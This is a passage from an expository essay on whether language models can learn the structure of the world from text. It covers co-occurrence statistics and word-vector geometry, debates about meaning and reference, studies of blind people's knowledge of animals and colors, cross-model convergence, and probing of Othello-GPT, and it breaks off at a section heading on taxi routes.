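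This is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of a world model. It doesn't count against the claim that text contains geography, since the geography in the fixed vectors also came from text. It also doesn't apply to experiments that change a model's activity. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed it at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written, the predicted decade changed, so the model was using at least some of this information.

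### Pointwise mutual information

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word counts give rise to circles, timelines and maps. They start with a standard measure of association called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words i and j,

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word by itself. Suppose "ski" and "December" each make up one word in a thousand. If they had nothing to do with each other, they would make up one nearby pair in a million. If they actually make up three in a million, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and a negative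 PMI means that they do so less often.

Dividing by the frequency of each word removes one kind of reporting bias. If journalists wrote about Las Vegas ten times as often, but in the same contexts, P(i, j) and P(i) would both rise tenfold and the PMI would stay the same. Extra coverage of a city therefore needn't change its position on the map. But PMI doesn't correct biases that affect particular pairs, such as when two distant cities are often mentioned together because they are rivals.

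Karkada and colleagues mostly use a close approximation to PMI that always lies between −2 and 2. If r is the ratio inside the logarithm, the approximation is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), so a ratio of 3 gives 1. They put these values in a table with a row and a column for every word.

Programs such as word2vec, which learn word vectors from co-occurrence, in effect compress this table. They assign each word a vector, a short list of numbers, so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the results gives roughly the table's entry for that pair. The best vectors come from the table's leading eigenvectors.

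### Four seasons

Suppose the table for the four seasons has these invented entries:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A season's name occurs near itself three times as often as expected by chance, near an adjacent season 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season about 1.1 times as often. These ratios depend only on how far apart the two seasons are, so they stay the same if we move every season forward by one. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry.

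An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. Take the list 1, 0, −1, 0, with one number per season. To multiply, we go along each row of the table, multiply each entry by the matching number in the list, and add up the results. The winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.9. The spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4, or 0. The summer and autumn rows give −0.9 and 0. The result is the original list multiplied by 0.9, so 0.9 is the list's eigenvalue. The table has four such lists:

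| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

To turn these lists into coordinates, we scale each one to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first list gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two lists with eigenvalue 0.9 put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points are the corners of a square, in the order of the year. Their coordinates are 0.67 times the cosine and sine of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

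The last list separates winter and summer from spring and autumn. Using it as a height raises two opposite corners of the square and lowers the other two, which makes a saddle. The vectors reproduce the table exactly with all four coordinates, and they still come fairly close with only the first three because the eigenvalue we dropped is small.

The square doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the entry is a for adjacent seasons and b for opposite seasons, the square's two eigenvalues are both 1 − b and the saddle's is 1 − 2a + b. The square is therefore the more important pattern whenever a is greater than b, that is, whenever adjacent seasons occur together more often than opposite ones.

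But people like to contrast summer with winter. If they did this so often that the entries were 0.1 for adjacent seasons and 0.4 for opposite ones, the square's eigenvalues would fall to 0.6 and the other pattern's would rise to 1.2. The vectors would then mainly separate summer and winter from spring and autumn, even though the actual year would be the same. The geometry comes from how people write about the seasons, so it matches the calendar only if they mostly mention neighboring seasons together.

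### Months, years and states

In English Wikipedia, months that are closer together in time seem to be mentioned together more often. Karkada and colleagues counted how often the 25,000 most common words appeared within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. The resulting value for two months depended mainly on the time between them and fell roughly exponentially as that time grew.

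Whenever each row of a table is the row above shifted along by one place, its eigenvectors are waves. The first two coordinates of month n are proportional to cos(30°n) and sin(30°n), which trace a circle once a year. The next two are proportional to cos(60°n) and sin(60°n), which go around twice a year, and so on. With an exponential falloff, the size of the kth wave is approximately proportional to

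1 / √(1 + (πkσ)²),

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association fades. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first. This is why a plot of the two most important coordinates shows a plain circle, while a plot of three shows the saddle that researchers compare to a Pringle.

May is in the wrong place in the word vectors because "may" is also a verb. It starts out in the wrong place in Google's Gemma 2, a small language model, too. If the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, it moves toward its proper place on the circle as the model processes the text.

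Historical years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve instead of a loop. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. This is reporting bias again, but here it only bends the curve and leaves the years in order.

The waves also explain why a simple probe can recover a date. A sum of enough waves of different frequencies closely approximates a straight line, so a weighted sum of the coordinates can approximate the year. Each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. The same argument applies to latitude and longitude, but two dimensions require more waves for the same precision.

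For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated what the patterns would look like if co-occurrence depended only on distance. The main patterns vary slowly across the map, and they found similar ones in word vectors and in Gemma 2, though the match wasn't perfect. They left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

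The proofs apply only to word vectors; the agreement with language models has been observed but not proved. The simplest proof assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for Wikipedia, but Karkada and colleagues also prove the result under a weaker assumption. Their predictions get the shapes and relative sizes of the waves right but usually get the overall scale wrong.

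### Removing the months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from phrases like "between March and April" by removing the information about which months occur together. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear, but in the calculation they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as expected by chance, and left the rest of the table alone. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the new vectors came close to reproducing the erased entries.

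Many words besides the names of months are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable that affects how often these words appear.

Suppose half of all texts are about winter and half are about summer. "Ski" and "December" are each 1.5 times as common as usual in the winter texts and half as common as usual in the summer ones. If the season is all that connects them, they occur together 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as often as chance in winter texts and 0.25 times as often in summer texts, for an average of 1.25. "August" has the opposite pattern, so "ski" and "August" occur together only 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, times as often as chance in both kinds of text. "January" has the same pattern as "December", so the two words get similar vectors even if we don't count how often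 they occur together.

The seasonal pattern strengthens as the vocabulary includes more seasonal words. Erasing the months' entries with each other changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so it barely affects the leading eigenvectors. In a smaller test, a table of just the 12 months and 10 seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but the order disappeared when Karkada and colleagues replaced the seasonal words with "one" through "seventeen".

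This is strong evidence that the circle reflects more than phrases that name two months. It is also a clear case of text statistics revealing something that influenced the writing without being stated. The table alone can't prove that a single hidden variable was responsible, for the same reason that Thomson's dice could produce what looked like a general factor. But we know from outside the text that seasons exist and affect what people do and write about.

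### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory from shifting the months along to any symmetry that forms a group, a set of changes that can be combined and undone. If a group of changes leaves the co-occurrence table the same, the word vectors consist of patterns that mathematicians can derive from the group. These patterns, called irreducible representations, play the role that sines and cosines play for the months.

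Storan and colleagues' musical example uses the chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval should leave the table roughly unchanged, and so should a reflection that swaps major and minor chords. They replaced each group of entries that should be equal with the group's average, which reduced the table for 24 chords from 300 separate numbers to 19. The reduced table still accounted for 82% of the variation. The leading pattern was the circle of fifths, in which C is next to G and G is next to D. The chords' positions matched the predicted ones almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98.

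The theorem starts from a symmetry in the text and applies regardless of where that symmetry came from. It covers both Bach's harmony, which follows human conventions, and the seasons, which come from the Earth's movement around the sun. A tidy geometry in a model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has learned a law of nature.

For the third example, Storan and colleagues used published data on how language models represent 188 stars and constellations. Earlier researchers had found that these representations lie on a sphere, much as the objects appear to from Earth. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere plus a series of finer patterns, like the faster waves for the months. These patterns appeared in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

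The celestial sphere was harder to find in text. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects closer together in the sky occurred together more often. Positions derived from these books matched the real sky with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the locations. Since they had chosen the books partly for this relation, the result shows only that some texts contain the pattern. A sample of Wikipedia about 130 times as large showed essentially no relation, because most of the names have other uses there. So a small amount of suitable text can be more informative than a much larger general corpus.

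Some patterns in word vectors come from structures other than a circle, line or sphere. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a similar account of categories, using a database that arranges words in a tree. On average, words farther apart on the tree occur together less often. Storan and colleagues note that their theory doesn't apply to the many families of words that have no such symmetry.

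### What the counts leave out

None of the counts in Karkada and colleagues' table depends on word order. "Spring follows winter" and "winter follows spring" contribute the same pairs. The entry for winter and spring therefore equals the entry for spring and winter, so a step forward in the year looks the same in the table as a step back.

If we swap spring and autumn in the seasons example, every entry in the table stays the same. A world in which winter gave way to autumn, then summer, then spring could therefore produce an identical table. Geometrically, the table fixes the distances between the corners of the square, but rotating or reflecting the square doesn't change those distances. A learner could tell that spring and autumn are both adjacent to winter, but not which one follows it.

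Maps have the same problem. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method couldn't distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, solved this by comparing the vectors of 25 European capitals with those of the words for north, south, east and west in eight languages. The farther north a city was, the closer its vector tended to be to "North" relative to "South". True latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in this north-south score, and true longitude for 10% of the variation in the east-west score. These relations were modest but enough to orient the map.

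Unordered co-occurrence counts can't use "before" and "after" to determine the direction of the seasons, because each season comes before one neighbor and after the other, which links both words to all four seasons. Historical sequences are easier. Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015), in *Time after Time in Words*, reported that co-occurrence could put US presidents in chronological order. If such a method doesn't show which end of the sequence comes first, knowing that Washington was the first president is enough to determine it. One fact would also be enough for the seasons, but it has to come from somewhere other than the unordered counts.

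Word order can supply the direction of the cycle. Suppose we count separately which season is mentioned first, and the entry for winter followed by spring is 0.5 while the entry for spring followed by winter is 0.3. The average is still 0.4, as in the original table, but exchanging spring and autumn now changes the entries. Real text probably contains a difference of this kind, because people often list months and seasons in calendar order. Language models process tokens in order, so they can use this difference. They need the direction to work out which month comes five months after November, since a circle with no direction gives both April and June.

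Words can appear in a different order from the events they describe. "The street was wet because it had rained" mentions the effect before the cause. A learner could infer the order of events from "because" and the verb tenses, but not just by counting which word comes first.

Knowing which event came first doesn't establish what caused what. Winter comes before spring but doesn't cause it. The seasons change because the Earth orbits the sun with its axis tilted. A circular arrangement of the seasons, even one that includes their direction in time, doesn't show what would happen if the axis were upright. A language model may well be able to answer that question because astronomers have explained it in writing, but it can't learn the answer from how often the names of the seasons occur together.

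## Learning from language about what one has never perceived

The best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the linguists Bender and Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns, and in time it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A itself.

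The octopus can get through small talk. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can respond with praise, because A will read sense into almost any friendly reply. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to suggest. It also couldn't recognize a coconut if it saw one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form, the observable marks and sounds of a language, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate.

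The octopus has two problems. It can't connect words to things, a connection philosophers call reference, and it can't work out what would happen if A did something with the sticks. A learner could have either problem without the other. Doctors who blamed malaria on bad air were still referring to malaria, though they were wrong about its cause. And the octopus might learn from the messages that a coconut cracks if it falls on a rock, yet be unable to recognize a coconut. The world-structure claim is about the second problem, so a failure of reference would not refute it. The bear example is also weaker against a language model than against the octopus, because the octopus has read only two people's messages, while a language model can learn from the many people who have written about how to fend off bears.

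### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no obvious object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has none at all. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to particular objects. A country could issue stamps that were made of clear glass, bigger than a house or only available online, and people would still recognize them as stamps because someone pays for them to have a letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to others (for stamps, payment, letters and delivery), and reference is one optional part of that role.

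If meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, researchers have to examine those relations to find out whether the model has meanings. They cannot tell from its training data or training objective. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn many of the right relations from text because human concepts generated the text. Similarly, people worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity generated.

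Piantadosi and Hill support their argument about learning from text with a result from the study of dynamical systems. A pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, but a record of positions is enough to recover both, because two positions in quick succession show how fast it is moving. More generally, a series of single measurements can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with many dimensions. Piantadosi and Hill regard text as a similarly partial record of thought. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

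Both examples show that a learner can infer something it never observes. Unlike the pendulum's recorder, which takes a reading at every moment, writers choose what to record. A learner that works backward from text will also arrive at the writers' concepts first, including mistaken ones such as the idea that bad air causes fevers. Piantadosi and Hill have a good answer to the claim that text-only models have no meanings at all, but a model's concepts can be rich and still be wrong about the world.

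### Reference without contact

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models can have referential as well as inferential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the inference that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle, while referential semantics concerns what the text is about. He finds five positions in the literature, ranging from "all syntax, no semantics" to the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer to things. He defends a sixth, that language models and chatbots alike have both kinds of semantics and that their reference has internal as well as external causes.

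The external causes are the chains of communication that pass a name from one speaker to the next. A man is called James because somebody gave him the name and others picked it up, not because he fits a description of Jameses. A model trained on their writing joins the chain. The internal causes are similarities of structure. If a model arranges its representations of colors the way people perceive them, somebody could line up the two arrangements and match each word to its color.

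Researchers have matched words between languages by representing English and German words as two clouds of points and rotating one cloud until it fits the other. Each English word then lies near its German translation. This can work without any dictionary to start from. Søgaard argues that it would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. That seems too strong, because both clouds come from text. If English and German speakers write similar things about dogs and cats, the relations between words could match without either model connecting its word for dogs to actual dogs. Søgaard does distinguish weak reference, to some other representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind.

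Matching by shape wouldn't work for something as symmetrical as the square of the four seasons, but whole vocabularies are usually irregular enough.

Søgaard's objection to the chatbot-only position is more convincing. Suppose a developer trains a model further on human feedback, but the model is already so good that none of its weights change. The position implies that the new copy understands language and the old one does not, even though they are identical. He also doubts that the external chain is enough. After reading "Benny slams the door", one model might learn to associate doors with slamming and another to associate them with Benny. Both have the same connection to the author, but only the first has learned anything useful about doors.

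### Whether a model uses the resemblance

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that almost anything can be mapped onto almost anything else. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say the frog represents the asteroids. Williams counts a correspondence as representation only if the system exploits it. Its processing must depend on the internal structure, and it must succeed at its tasks because that structure matches the thing outside. Cells in a rat's hippocampus plausibly meet both conditions, since models of how rats plan a route rely on the match between connections among the cells and distances in the maze.

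Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment in which a model named the capital of Poland by adding a vector to its internal activity. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing China, the output moved toward Beijing. However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second condition is harder to test because text also resembles the world. A model whose internal arrangement of colors matches human color vision may be relying only on how people use color words, and the match to vision may be a side effect. To illustrate the difference, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone notices. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland even though it accurately reflects what people write.

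He proposes an experiment using cases where word statistics and geography differ. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activity to fit the true capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change helps the model more. An earlier study pushed models' activity for a city away from the values that matched the city's true coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. But it did not try a similar adjustment for word statistics, so the models may have been relying on those.

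Williams also thinks the measure of success should depend on how developers trained the model. Training on raw text rewards likely words, while training on human feedback can reward true answers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models already meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, including similarity of structure.

### Animals that blind people have never seen

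The philosopher John Locke argued that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might think yellow was a texture. Studies of people blind from birth provide data on this kind of question, but blind people don't learn from text alone. They have felt fur and feathers, they hear and move about, and they can ask questions, so their knowledge of appearance shows what language can convey to a learner with those advantages.

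In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Participants got cards with animal names in Braille or print. They put animals in order of size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. They also picked the odd one out from sets of three and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

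For the sorting tasks, Kim and colleagues recorded how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' results. They also compared individuals with the sighted group. To measure how easy each feature is to put into words, they calculated an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles briefly and in the same terms.

| | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
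|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

When asked about animals' appearance, blind people did worst on color. Sighted people sorted the animals into white, pink, black and gray piles, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. If they did, they should have done best on color, which is the easiest to describe.

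Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, and the blind participants' mistakes fit this well. Half of them said that hippos have fur, 45% said this of rhinos and 30% of elephants, while nearly all the sighted participants chose skin. Fur is a sensible guess, since most land mammals have it. Such mistakes were very rare for birds, and 90% of the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. For sharks, 55% of blind participants chose scales and 75% of sighted participants chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are tiny and hard to see, so people who inferred the answer from "fish" were more likely to be right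 than people who relied on sight.

The blind participants' knowledge was also coarser. Both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found the same pattern in gestures and lists of features. Blind and sighted people shared a lot of knowledge but differed in the details, most of all for animals.

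### What the word statistics contain

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan objected that blind people might get this knowledge of animals' appearance directly from patterns of word use. They used word vectors to measure how close the animals' names were to each other and to words such as "feathers" and "skin". The programs that learn such vectors have no mechanism for inferring that a bird has feathers, yet the vectors partly reproduced the judgments of both blind and sighted participants. Like the blind participants' answers, the vectors contained much less information about color than about shape. They also reflected which animals belong to the same family, so a person could pick this up from language too.

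In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that they had always accepted the importance of language but doubted that people learn by tallying words. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the word vectors. The vectors matched people's judgments of shape but not of texture, and they implied that goldfish have feathers, which no participant would say. Someone who hears that a "florb" is a kind of bird can infer that it has wings without first encountering "florb" and "wings" in similar sentences.

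A second objection, raised by Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, was that sighted people may not mention the typical colors of animals even though they can easily describe them. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, only 25% of the colors attached to the 30 animals were the typical ones. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent color was wrong, as in "white elephant". The same reporting bias makes green bananas so common in books. Blind people's inconsistent answers about color are therefore what learning from descriptions would produce.

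That seems to defeat the original argument against learning from descriptions, at least for color, but it doesn't explain the furry hippos, which nobody is likely to have described. Ostarek and colleagues also point out that inference requires prior knowledge, such as that ostriches are birds, which blind people must have learned from somebody. They suspect that description and inference depend on each other too much to rank. In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) maintained their distinction between what people learn from language and what counts of neighboring words contain.

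The hippo example is the most informative part of the exchange for the question of causal structure. The blind participants combined two things people say, that hippos are mammals and that mammals have fur, and concluded that hippos have fur, which is false and absent from the text. The same reasoning gives the right answer for sharks. A learner that reasons this way can go well beyond its corpus, but its conclusions are only as good as its general rules, and it needs particular facts to find the exceptions.

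Inference might explain why blind people do better with general principles of color than with the colors of particular animals. In a later experiment by the same team, described in The Brighter Side's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, blind and sighted people heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another of the same kind was to be the same color. Both groups gave the same answers, and nobody could have remembered a description of the objects because they were invented.

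### Why red is hot

Many people born blind say that red is hot and blue is cold. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalyzed ratings that 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people had given nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, calm to angry and unripe to ripe.

To predict the ratings from text, they subtracted the word vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" to get a direction from cold to hot, then computed the cosine between that direction and each color's vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (1, 3), so the direction is (2, −2). If "red" is (2, 1), its cosine is about 0.32, and if "blue" is (1, 2), its cosine is about −0.32, which puts red on the hot side and blue on the cold side.

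With vectors trained on fiction, a one-standard-deviation rise in this measure went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. These figures fell only to 0.58 and 0.37 when van Paridon and colleagues adjusted for direct word associations, a few of which might have produced the result. For example, 18% of people say "green" when asked what "unripe" brings to mind. The blind participants also agreed less with each other than the sighted ones did.

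Fiction predicted the ratings better than a web collection about ten times its size, perhaps because novels often describe characters as turning blue with cold or green with jealousy. But a survey of 100 students found no relation between how much fiction they read and how close their ratings were to the vectors, though one might expect such a relation if this explanation were right.

A learner can pick up an association between a color and another property from text in several ways. "Red" and "hot" may occur in the same sentence. "Green" and "unripe" may both describe tomatoes without ever appearing together. Or "white" may occur with "snow", which is close in meaning to "cold". Word vectors combine all of these, so accurate predictions from them don't show which way a blind person learned the association.

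Learning an association from text does not show that it is true. Embers do glow red, but blue stars are hotter than red ones, and jealous people do not turn green. A person who learns from novels that blue is cold has learned an association that English speakers make, but may wrongly conclude that a blue gas flame is cool. Physics books correct this by explaining how temperature affects the color of glowing objects. Text contains both the association and the correction, but only the correction lets a reader predict what would happen if an object were heated.

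### Ratings of more than four thousand words

In 2025 Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how much people experience the thing through each of their senses, or through actions with a body part such as the hand or foot.

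The models agreed with people most on the first group of scales, less on those for the senses, and least on those for actions. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on scales related to vision. This suggests that images supplied something the text had not, although the two kinds of model also differ in size and in other training.

Like the studies of blind people, the result suggests that language conveys some things much better than others. It is less relevant to causal structure, because ratings of how much "ball" involves the foot measure how people experience balls. A model could misjudge those ratings even if it has learned that a kick sends a ball across the field. The models tested are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's models have learned.

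### Whether text and image models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between models trained on text and those trained on images, because all of them are converging on the same underlying reality. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if text gave a distorted picture of the world, since models trained on text should then differ from those trained on photographs.

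The argument starts from events in the world that produce both pictures and sentences. Some training methods teach a model to distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. Under ideal conditions, such a model's measure of similarity approaches the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations, the same quantity that produces the circle of months. Suppose snow and sledges occur together three times as often as chance would predict. If every event leads to exactly one kind of picture and exactly one word, then the pictures of snow and sledges occur together at that same rate, and so do the words. A model trained on the pictures and a model trained on the words therefore end up with the same PMI.

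The argument depends mainly on the condition that each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one word, and real writing violates it. A photograph of a fruit bowl shows that the bananas are yellow, but a writer describing the bowl may not mention their color. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and text can carry different information. No photograph, for example, conveys everything in a sentence about freedom of speech.

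To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues took pictures with captions and found each picture's nearest neighbors according to an image model and each caption's nearest neighbors according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbors that the two models have in common. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement. They left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

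Later tests have supported a weaker version of the claim. In 2025 Jha and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that a program could translate one text model's vectors into another's without any matched examples. This is striking evidence of shared structure, but most of the models compared had learned from text, so they could also share its distortions. In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but text and image models still agreed to a significant extent about which items are close neighbors.

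*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, also from 2026, found that agreement between text and image models fell substantially when the comparison used millions of examples instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a picture of a bear may be some other large animal, and two models can easily agree on it. A much larger collection contains many bears, so the models agree only if they match the picture to the same one. The remaining agreement was mostly about broad categories, where blind and sighted people also agreed best.

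Perfect convergence between two models would make it less likely that an association is only a quirk of how people write, but it wouldn't show that the models represent cause and effect. They could agree exactly on how closely umbrellas and rain go together without either representing the fact that opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

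## Small models trained on sequences from a known world

Nobody knows everything that a large language model's training text states outright, so it is hard to tell what the model has inferred. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating millions of sequences of events from a small world with exact rules, such as a board game or a street map, and training a network from scratch on only those sequences. Because they know the rules and the state of the world at every step, they can check what the network has learned against the truth. They can also withhold particular facts to see whether the network infers them.

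Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, which pass a sequence through a series of processing stages called layers.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves doesn't include these color changes, so anyone working out which moves are legal has to keep track of the board.

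In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares in the order the players filled them. The lists did not give the colors of the discs or show which squares are next to each other. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterward.

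There are far too many possible games to memorize. As a further check, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without the games that start with it, which make up a quarter of all games. The network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

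To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed. They then compared the network's next-move predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had done nothing. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These cases are especially good evidence because no training game could have included those boards.

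Linear probes worked once researchers changed the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear probe can't compute this either-or combination because it only takes a weighted sum. With the new labels, they could control the predicted moves by simple vector arithmetic. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers' labels don't match how the network represents the world.

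The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They reported up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' internal features to the board without labeled examples.

### The board or just the legal moves

A network could track the board without learning a general rule for flipping discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which Othello-GPT seemed to rely on a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that D3 changes color when a player who holds E3 takes C3 and the opponent holds D3. Hundreds of such rules, each covering a few squares, could handle almost every position.

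This seems less damaging than it sounds, because the official rule is also about short lines of discs, and a collection of local rules that is right 99.99% of the time contains most of the same information in a less compact form. The difference would matter on a bigger board, where a person could apply the general rule immediately but the local rules would not cover the new squares.

Vafa and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small sample, and checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board got the same label. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one that had not been trained on any games before fine-tuning (0.71). When they fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the predicted boards often contained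 errors but still had exactly the right set of legal next moves.

One would expect a network trained to predict the next move to treat two boards as the same if they allow the same next moves, because doing so doesn't make its next prediction worse. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features* (2026) examines why the network nevertheless keeps track of squares that don't matter yet. It proposes that some of this information becomes useful for later moves, and that the network applies the same computation at every step, whether or not a given square matters then.

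*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports evidence that Othello-GPT's activity also distinguishes the rules of the game. The researchers gave the network three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell which rule a move had broken, even though the network's training games contained only legal moves.

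### Taxi routes in Manhattan

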